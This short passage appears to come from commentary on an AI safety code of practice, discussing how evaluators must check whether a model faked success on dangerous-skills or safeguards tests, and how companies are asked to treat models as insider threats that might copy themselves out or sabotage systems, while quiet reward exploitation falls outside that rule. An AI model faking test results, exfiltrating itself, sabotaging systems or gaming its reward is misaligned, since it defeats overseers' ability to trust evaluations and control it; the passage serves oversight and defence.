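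Evaluators need to check how a model earned its score on tests of both dangerous skills and safeguards, because it can fake success on either. A missed cheat does more harm on a safeguards test, where it makes the model look safer than it is. On a dangerous-skills test, it makes the model look more dangerous than it is, which is at least a cautious mistake.

The code also asks companies to protect their models against insider threats, including threats from the models themselves. A company has to consider that a model might copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage them. The suggested protections include running models in isolated environments. Treating models as insiders removes one of the difficulties with DO-326A, because an insider can be a threat despite having permission to be there. But the requirement covers only theft and sabotage. A model that quietly exploits a flaw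 in its training reward does neither, and the company would have to catch it through its evaluations.
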